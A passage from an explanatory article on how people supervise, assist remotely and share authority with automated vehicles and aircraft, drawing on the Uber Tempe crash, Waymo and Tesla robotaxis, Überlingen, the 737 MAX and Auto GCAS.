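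Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. About five months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had given the remaining operator a tablet for recording unusual events, which simplified that task but required her to look away from the road. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. (The NTSB does not assign legal blame.)

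The misconduct extended beyond one employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, and it dismissed nine of them. There were probably more, because Uber checked infrequently and usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. Her training and experience did not keep her attention on the road, and each uneventful trip may have made watching seem less necessary.

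### When supervision works

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, although her phone was already streaming the show. In the crash, she had to notice for herself that she needed to intervene, and she failed to do so. This is only one incident, but it fits the experiments in which sounds produced faster takeovers.

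Some evidence suggests that trained test drivers can supervise an automated car. From September 2016 until shortly before the Tempe crash, Uber's automated test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The test car was the striking vehicle in only two, and in one of those the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. For most of this period, Uber used two operators per car. The record suggests that the operators and the software together kept the cars from hitting things often, but it does not include the number of errors the operators caught, which is needed to calculate how well they supervised.

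When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It later limited operators to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. Reducing the speed from 44 mph to 25 mph more than halves the stopping distance, from about 170 feet to about 80, for an operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the Tempe car could. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept Volvo's system switched on, so the car depended less on the operator in the final second. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem, but it had no measurements of how attentive the operators now were.

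Uber also began to monitor the operators' attention in real time. If an operator looks away for several seconds, a camera system alerts them and sends a report to a supervisor. In the Tempe crash, an alert after three seconds would have come about three seconds before the impact. The operator would then have had one or two seconds to look up, find the pedestrian and brake, depending on how one calculates the last useful moment, and that might not have been enough.

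Reporting to a supervisor may be more valuable than alerting the operator. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road where the crash later occurred, the operator glanced away from the road for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, seven glances lasted at least three seconds each. A supervisor who received reports of these glances could have ended the drive well before the car reached the pedestrian.

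Cameras show where a driver is looking, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else, or see a truck without realising that the car has not detected it.

Supervision is therefore most credible at low speeds, with a clear alert, a second person to help, and an employer that checks on its operators and can remove them. It is better still if the supervisor has minutes rather than seconds to respond, as in the plants where Bainbridge thought people could shut down a process themselves. Fast traffic rarely allows this, so the car must be able to handle the emergencies that develop most quickly.

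### Tesla's owners as supervisors

An owner using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) has few of these advantages. The car can be travelling at motorway speed, usually with no second person assigned to watch, and the owner has no employer who can end the drive. The car's driver monitoring has to provide most of the supervision that Uber later divided between cameras, colleagues and managers.

The NTSB has criticised this kind of supervision for years. It found that the probable causes of Tesla crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018 included inattention and overreliance on the automation. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to develop better ways to detect when drivers are not engaged and alert them. Most replied with plans to do so.

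By September 2026, NHTSA was conducting several investigations of Tesla's self-driving software, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). One concerned dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while the software was doing part of the driving. Some of these cars hit other vehicles and injured people. Another concerned crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, including one that killed a pedestrian. NHTSA was also investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly.

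The red-light cases test supervision directly because an attentive driver should usually recognise the error. But the driver may expect the car to brake late, as it has before, and realise too late that it won't. In fog, the driver cannot see well either, so the driver and the cameras are likely to miss the same pedestrian, as two similar sensors might.

These investigations do not show how often supervision fails, because that rate depends on both the errors drivers miss and the errors they catch. The incidents reveal some of the missed errors but not the number caught, since a driver who brakes in time for a red light leaves no crash for NHTSA to investigate.

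### Removing the supervisor

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A passenger who sees a hazard cannot steer or brake, so any human help has to come from outside the vehicle.

NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) describes it as an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, of which 45 were registered in Texas at the time. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, many of which assume that a car has a human driver. NHTSA is checking whether Tesla wrongly assumed that some of them did not apply. The audit therefore did not arise from a crash, and its result will provide little evidence of how well the Cybercab drives.

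Tesla says the Cybercab is safer than a human driver, a claim its speakers emphasised at the launch. The company told NHTSA that it had certified every Cybercab as compliant with federal safety standards and would expand the service gradually. Manufacturers whose vehicles do not meet the standards can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that this limit would not apply to the Cybercab, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars also lack a driver's controls, obtained an exemption in August.

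Critics doubt Tesla's reading of the law. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told reporters he saw no reasonable interpretation under which the Cybercab could comply. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, expects Tesla to rely on a "creative interpretation" of the rules. He warned in International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* that regulators could take years to resolve the dispute while the cars stayed on the road. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed the law.

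Bainbridge's argument partly supports Tesla on safety. If people supervise reliable machines badly, a steering wheel may offer little more than reassurance, and a company that removes it can no longer count on a driver to correct the software's mistakes. In the invented figures above, removing the supervisor who catches half of the errors would only double the number that get through, from one per two million miles to one per million, whereas removing the supervisor of the least reliable machine would multiply the number by a hundred.

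Tesla's argument therefore depends on how often its software makes dangerous errors when nobody is there to correct them. Miles driven under an owner's supervision are hard to use as evidence for this, because the owners prevented some crashes. The company's Model Y robotaxis, which began driverless service in Texas in 2025, should provide better evidence, but only from trips without a backup driver on board.

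## Remote assistance

Companies that run driverless cars and trucks employ staff to help the vehicles remotely, but differ in how much these workers may do.

In remote monitoring, a person watches vehicles from a distance for signs of trouble. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates over a radio link. Remote assistance, which the worker in Michigan gave after the Santa Monica crash, is limited to information and advice. Zoox's staff do both monitoring and assistance, but they give guidance only when a car sends a request. Waymo's staff don't watch the cars between requests.

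Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. He sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). One of the replies, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), compares the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. The table is based on six of the replies.

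| Company | What a remote worker may do | Where the workers are |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Nevada |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | United States |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
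| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or nudge the car; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Texas and California |

Waymo says it does not use remote driving, but one of its tools comes close. A specially trained worker could prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a traffic lane onto the shoulder. Waymo told Markey in its letter that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

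### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a hotel to collect a passenger and finds cones and a hand-painted sign across half the driveway. According to Motional's letter, its car in a scene like this detects that something is unusual, stops, and sends a request with a description of the situation and a plan for getting through it. At Waymo, software would then match the request with an available worker certified for that type of question.

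Zoox's workers can see and hear what the car's sensors detect, and can see what the car intends to do next. Motional gives its workers the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. The worker may only have to answer yes or no, or approve the car's plan. If the plan is poor, the worker can suggest another, such as two lane changes that take the car around the blocked area. (Some of Waymo's requests have nothing to do with the road, such as checking whether the last passenger left the car clean.)

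The car then compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment. Waymo cites a video in which one of its cars waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. May Mobility's system can also adjust a suggestion before following it. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional's car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

According to Waymo, workers answer within seconds on average, and the car keeps working on the problem in the meantime. It solves the vast majority of its questions before a worker replies. After each request the worker returns to a common pool, and the next question may come from a different car in a different city. The worker therefore starts each request with none of the background that Bainbridge's plant operators gathered before a shift, though the question is usually much narrower than the ones those operators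 faced.

### Knowing when to ask

A supervisor in the driver's seat has to notice the machine's mistakes. Waymo's remote workers get no chance to do so, because the car's software determines when to request help. The software therefore needs a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty. If it classifies a closed freeway lane as open with high confidence, the car will drive in without requesting help.

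Engineers choose how uncertain the car must be before it requests help. In an invented example, a fleet meets 1,000 unusual scenes and would dangerously misjudge 20 of them. At one setting, the cars send 100 requests, which cover 15 of those 20 scenes. At a more cautious setting, they send 300 requests, which cover 18. The second setting triples the workers' load to catch three more mistakes, and it still misses two. Waymo leans towards caution, since its cars may request more context even when they could confidently proceed.

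A fall in requests may therefore mean that the cars can handle more scenes, or that they now fail to request help when they need it. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, which it attributes to better lane changes and avoidance. That is plausible, but both figures are shares of the requests the cars sent. To find out whether the cars request help when they should, a company has to review drives in which they made no request.

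### Seventy workers for three thousand cars

Waymo told Markey on 17 February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or one worker for roughly 43 cars. About half the workers were in the United States and half in two cities in the Philippines. The US workers included an Event Response Team that deals with collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Waymo published the same staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet has since grown, so the ratio may have changed.

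Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with workers overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. Tesla replied that all its remote operators were its own employees in Austin and Palo Alto, and that the Palo Alto group was a backup for the Austin service. It did not disclose how many operators it had.

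Whether 70 workers are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each response takes. Waymo declined to publish its request rate, calling it a trade secret. It argued that the raw number did not matter for judging its driving system, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. But the rate still affects whether people can answer the remaining requests in time, as became clear in San Francisco in December 2025.

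### The blackout in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

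A calculation with invented request rates shows how quickly this can happen. If each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests create 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours, of work every hour. That keeps 25 people busy, so a staff of 70 looks ample. If the cars send requests four times as often, the work requires 100 people, 30 more than the staff.

The 70 workers can then answer 8,400 of the 12,000 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. If the workers answer in order, a car that sends a request at the end of the first hour waits about 26 minutes for a reply. The real backlog may grow more slowly, because cars sometimes resolve problems without help, or faster, because a stopped car can block others that then send requests too. It also depends on how many of the workers on duty hold the right certificate.

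A small staff can cover a large fleet because the cars usually run into trouble at different times. An event that confuses many cars at once, such as a blackout, can leave too few staff to help them all.

SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports from a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company that had led to the delays. Waymo apologised and said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline that firefighters and police use to reach the company, so people trying to move the cars had to wait too.

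Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems largely right, but the software's threshold for requesting help contributed to the workers' load. A company has to set that threshold and the number of workers together, and test both against an unusually high number of requests.

More staff might not have cleared the streets. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Somebody may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

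Tesla used the episode to promote its own service. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Tesla (2026) wrote that the outage had not affected its cars and that they had completed every ride that day. But the cars had driver assistance, and TechSpot notes that the service relied on human drivers in the cars as well as remote operators. The comparison is good evidence that a person at the wheel can cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, but it does not show that Tesla's remote operators could have handled the same surge of requests from empty cars.

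### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote worker's answer can be prompt and still be wrong. One clear example comes from Waymo's problems with school buses, although the original defect did not involve remote workers.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, explains that the company designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a stopped bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the way. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. The software had high confidence in its assessment, so there was no uncertainty to trigger a request for remote assistance.

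Waymo updated its fleet's software between 5 and 17 November so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying put. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but officials in Texas had documented 19 incidents by then, so the defect may not explain every case.

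The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, but nobody was hurt.

On East Oltorf Street, the car acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo emphasises that its system can refuse unsafe advice, but that protection works best when the advice is a path and the sensors can detect something in the way. Here the car had asked about a fact it was unsure of, so if the lane ahead was clear, a collision check would have found no reason to reject the answer.

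A safer design would let the car accept "yes" from one worker but require a second opinion before acting on "no". Waiting for a bus that has switched its signals off wastes a few seconds, whereas passing one that is loading could kill a child. The extra check would slow the service slightly and add to the workload, which matters on a day like the blackout.

The NTSB has not published an explanation for the worker's answer or determined the probable cause. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the worker replied, which might have made its signals look inactive, but that is only a guess. The mistake came from one of Waymo's American centres, which at least complicates the argument over the Philippines.

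It is also unclear how many other violations involved remote workers. The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's inquiry into the recall covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo had finished the update. If wrong answers from remote workers caused some of these incidents, the update could have fixed the original defect without preventing them.

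Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's cars safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo later said it had received no citations since March 2026 (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation. With so many encounters, even careful workers will make mistakes. If the cars asked about 1,000 buses a week and workers answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, they would still give about one wrong answer a week.

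### Delay, lost connections and the workers themselves

Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A round trip to the Philippines therefore takes about half a second, not counting the time the worker needs to think. In that half-second, a car at 65 mph travels about 48 feet and a car at 10 mph about 7 feet. This is a good reason to limit remote driving to very low speeds, as Tesla does. Delay matters much less for advice, since the car keeps monitoring the road and can discard an outdated suggestion.

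Medians say little about the worst moments, however. Markey had asked for the worst-case delay as well, and Waymo did not give one.

If the connection fails completely, Waymo's cars should continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's drive themselves to a safe stop. Interiano explains that Aurora requires a truck to remain safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. These rules are sensible for one vehicle, but many vehicles may lose their connection at once. The power cut in San Francisco also disrupted mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking the streets during an earthquake or fire. They might make an evacuation more dangerous even if each car had reached its minimal risk condition.

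Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators need to control how companies use remote operations. At present the companies' own rules vary considerably:

- Waymo requires a driving licence, a clean record, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Its workers in the Philippines may hold a Philippine licence, must speak English at an upper-intermediate level, and learn the road rules of the places they serve.
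- Tesla requires a US licence held for at least three years, and shifts typically include 7.5 hours of active work.
- Aurora assigns 12-hour shifts, day or night.
- May Mobility gives its workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

A driving licence shows that someone once learned the rules of the road, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise a school bus's signals on a screen within seconds. Training on recorded events, which Waymo also uses, is probably more relevant. Waymo measures its workers on correctness and speed, which can conflict, particularly when a queue is building up. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice, but that doesn't show how often the workers' answers are right.

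### Ships under remote control

People on shore have a larger role in shipping. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, classes a ship that people control from elsewhere, with no crew aboard, as its third degree of autonomy. The people in the remote operations centre may watch the ship continuously and steer it, neither of which Waymo allows its remote workers to do with its cars.

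The IMO has been preparing a code for autonomous ships. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary code in May 2026, then a period of gathering experience, and a mandatory code taking effect in January 2032. Drafts require every autonomous ship to have a human master, who may be on shore but must have the means to intervene. A Waymo worker, by contrast, is not responsible for a particular car and may deal with one for only a few seconds.

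Continuous remote control suits ships partly because it usually gives operators more time to act than they would have with a car. A large cargo ship can take several minutes to stop, so on the open sea its operators have to plan well ahead, and half a second of delay hardly matters. In a crowded harbour they have less room for error. Losing the connection is a harder problem for a ship than for a car, because a ship in deep water cannot pull over or drop anchor, and it will drift if it stops its engines. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the ship should do in each part of the voyage, such as hold its position, head for open water or continue to a place where a crew can board.

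## Whose command prevails when person and machine disagree

Waymo's cars have final authority over their path and may reject one that a remote worker suggests. The draft code for autonomous ships gives that authority to a person, requiring a human master who can intervene. Designers and regulators have to decide whose command prevails before the machine goes into service, because a disagreement may leave only seconds to act.

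### Three rules of authority

The simplest rule is that the person always prevails. A person who realises that a sensor reading is false can then stop the machine from acting on it and causing a crash, but a disoriented pilot can also fly a sound aircraft into a hillside. If the machine always prevails, it can correct the disoriented pilot, but nobody can stop it when its sensor reading is false.

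Under a third rule, authority depends on how much time is left and who has the better information. A driver with ten seconds to spare who sees a police officer waving traffic back should overrule the car's plan to continue. A car that detects a pedestrian one second ahead should brake without waiting for the driver. This rule avoids the worst errors of the other two, but people may be unsure which case they are in, and two crews may apply it differently, as two aircraft crews did over southern Germany in 2002.

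### Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of equipment on the ground. It first warns a crew that another aircraft may be on a conflicting course. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so the advisory prevails only if they follow it.

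On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigator BFU, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
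| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS issues "climb" to its crew and "descend" to the Boeing crew |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing crew |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev crew |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

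When the first advisory sounded in the Tupolev, a copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that it said "climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

The controller had much worse information than the captain supposed. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. He didn't know what TCAS had advised, and he missed the Boeing crew's report that they were descending. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. His direct telephone lines were out of service, so a controller in Karlsruhe who noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision could not reach him.

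The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. They would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. If the Boeing crew had ignored TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them. If the Tupolev crew had obeyed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically.

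The rules contributed to this confusion. BFU found that the international and national regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. After the crash, according to the German broadcaster DW, European officials insisted that pilots had to obey the onboard system, while Russian officials expected them to consider both instructions before deciding. Under the Russian approach, a crew has to weigh the two instructions within seconds, at night, without knowing how overworked the controller is.

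Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes an earlier incident that served as a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people in total nearly collided after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. By his account, the pilots saw each other and the aircraft missed by 35 feet.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow a TCAS advisory regardless of what a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. It later recommended that advisories also be sent to controllers automatically, so that they would know what a crew had been told to do. The case for giving TCAS priority applies only to the choice between climbing and descending in the last half-minute before a possible collision. TCAS, unlike the controller, had coordinated that choice with the other aircraft.

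### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down without a pilot's command when it calculated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that this aircraft's replacement sensor was improperly calibrated. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down when there was no need.

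In principle the pilots had final authority. Boeing had assumed, in line with US guidance, that they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that this assumption, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", was incorrect. The pilots took longer and did not understand what was happening. According to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*, Boeing had given pilots inadequate documentation, and several alerts at once overwhelmed this crew. The investigators also criticised the crew's training and coordination and the airline's maintenance. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their final report.

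The pilots could overrule the software, but it prevailed in practice because it kept repeating its action. Pulling the nose up did not correct the sensor, so the software acted on the same false reading again. A lasting override has to stop the machine from trying again until someone has found out what is wrong.

Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia, killing 157 people (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*). All 737 MAX aircraft were then grounded.

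Bloomfield and Rushby list Boeing's MCAS among system failures. In these failures, parts that may each meet their requirements interact disastrously, sometimes after a fault in one of them. They attribute many such failures to engineers drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. MCAS depended on the pilots' response as much as on the sensor. A second sensor could have helped even without showing which one was wrong, because the software could have switched itself off whenever the two disagreed.

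### Taking control from a fighter pilot

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has more authority than TCAS and has had better results than MCAS. It pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, which can happen when a fighter pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too much on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

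The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because it includes a later incident. Both organisations helped develop the system, and counting a "save" requires a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. There is little doubt in some cases, such as the one in Jackman (2016), *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, which describes cockpit video of what was considered the fourth confirmed save. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from such crashes, but this is a claim about capability that the number of saves cannot confirm.

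Pilots would soon distrust a system that interrupted deliberate low flying. Air Combat Command, which operates the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur. This is easier for an automatic system than for a warning, which must leave the pilot time to react. Suppose a jet is losing 100 metres of height per second and needs 130 metres to level off. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds to react has to sound at 330 metres, even if the pilot already intends to pull up at 250. An automatic system can wait until the aircraft is much closer to 130 metres, by which time a pilot who meant to pull up has usually done so.

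According to Defence Blog, the system works without any action from pilots, but they can override it. It can therefore help an unconscious pilot and still let an alert one cancel a false activation.

AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that Autoland activated itself and landed a twin-engine Beechcraft in Colorado after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure. Low pressure can leave a crew short of oxygen, so a machine may need authority even when there are many minutes left to act.

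### When machine priority is justified

A simple calculation explains why the same rule can save one aircraft and destroy another. Suppose the machine is about to take an action that the person has not taken. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and s the probability that the person would deal with a real danger without help. L is the harm from a crash and C the average harm from acting needlessly. If the machine's action always prevents the crash when the danger is real, machine priority reduces the expected harm when

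p(1 − s)L > (1 − p)C

If the person would avoid a crash half the time when the danger is real, and a crash is 100 times as harmful as a needless action, giving the machine priority is worthwhile when the danger is real in more than about 2% of activations. If a needless action is as harmful as a crash, that threshold rises to two-thirds. Auto GCAS is closer to the first case, because an unnecessary pull-up usually just spoils a manoeuvre. MCAS was closer to the second, because pushing the nose down soon after take-off can itself cause a crash.

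The formula also shows what engineers need to establish before they give a machine priority:

- The task is narrow, so that they can test enough situations to estimate p and C.
- The sensing is reliable and independent of whatever misled the person, which raises p.
- The person has too little time, or is unfit to act, which lowers s.
- The person knows how to disengage the machine and it stays disengaged, which lowers C.

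MCAS and TCAS at Überlingen both had narrow tasks. MCAS had poor sensing, and pilots were badly prepared to stop it. TCAS used sensing independent of the controller's radar and had very little time. The pilots could also easily disobey it, which is useful if an advisory is dangerous but in this case allowed the collision.

### Braking against the driver's wishes

Automatic emergency braking is the system in ordinary cars most like Auto GCAS. Its task is narrow, and it can act later than a warning because it doesn't have to allow time for the driver to react. At 30 mph a hard stop takes about 40 feet. A warning that gives the driver 1.5 seconds to react has to come at about 106 feet, when a pedestrian at the kerb may still step back. Uber's braking delay in Tempe left the emergency to the operator instead of the machine.

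The conditions on sensing and on needless actions are harder to meet. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause the car behind to hit it. False alarms can also outnumber real ones, as with closed lanes, and this lowers p.

If a firm press on the accelerator cancels automatic braking, a driver who needs to break through the barrier of a level crossing as a train approaches can do so, but the braking no longer protects a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake. The two cases can't be distinguished from the pedal alone. At low speed with an obstacle directly ahead, the mistake is probably more common than the emergency, which supports making the override harder, but not impossible, to trigger in that situation.

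### When a passenger wants to stop

A passenger in a robotaxi may notice smoke in the cabin, feel ill or realise that the car has entered a closed lane. The car has better information about the traffic behind it and where it can stop, so it makes sense to let the passenger decide whether to end the trip and let the car choose the place, within a short time limit. If a passenger demanded an immediate stop on a freeway, the car would continue to the next exit or a wide shoulder, unless continuing would be more dangerous than stopping at once.

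California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 deployment rules, requires driverless passenger vehicles to have a two-way link to remote support for failures and other conditions that endanger people. Talking to remote support can clear up an ambiguous request, but it takes longer than pressing a button. The passenger in the San Francisco work zone would have needed the car to respond before anyone had finished explaining the situation.

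### Directions from police and firefighters

Police and firefighters have legal authority and often know things that a self-driving car's sensors cannot detect, for example that a building may collapse or an ambulance needs the lane. Their instructions should generally override the car's route, the passenger's choice of destination and a remote worker's advice. But the car should not hit somebody because an officer waved it forward, so its emergency braking should stay active unless a responder deliberately takes manual control.

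California law gives responders authority mainly through people at the company. Under a section of the vehicle code that took effect on 1 July 2026, published by FindLaw, companies that run driverless vehicles must:

- answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with a remote human operator who knows the state of the vehicles;
- fit cars with a voice link that reaches such an operator within 30 seconds;
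- ensure that the operator can immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs;
- give police and firefighters access to any manual override the car has, and train them to use it.

The law does not require every car to have an override, and its voice link and override access requirements do not apply to heavy trucks. The DMV cannot renew a permit or approve a larger operational design domain unless the company certifies that it meets the applicable requirements.

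These powers are most useful when a car has already stopped in the wrong place. A car moving at 25 mph covers about 1,100 feet in the 30 seconds the company has to answer a call, so calling cannot stop it from driving over a fire hose just ahead. The car has to recognise a responder's signals itself. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block a Waymo with their patrol vehicles during the traffic break in November 2026. The article also mentions a Waymo that drove through a Los Angeles police standoff the previous December, while officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

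A valid instruction can be impossible for a heavy truck to follow. For example, a firefighter might send a truck towards a bridge that is too low for it. Under the rules for heavy trucks, remote staff must obey responders who direct a truck onto a detour, but if the detour conflicts with limits on height, length or weight, the company must ensure that the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it can use the road. The DMV also requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands, since someone imitating an official might immobilise a car or clear a whole district of cars.

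The emergency geofencing rule described earlier leaves the company some discretion. The DMV's announcement says that vehicles inside a restricted area must leave, but the law requires only that the company send the instruction within two minutes. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency aligned its rule with the statute's wording after commenters objected that the draft went further. The company therefore meets the deadline by sending the instruction, even if a car needs longer to get out.

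Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with responders. A new California law, which takes effect in July 2028, will introduce local penalties for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes. It will also require companies to provide technicians who can help at the scene, which would be valuable when a car will not move and remote staff are busy, as they were during the San Francisco blackout.

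### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

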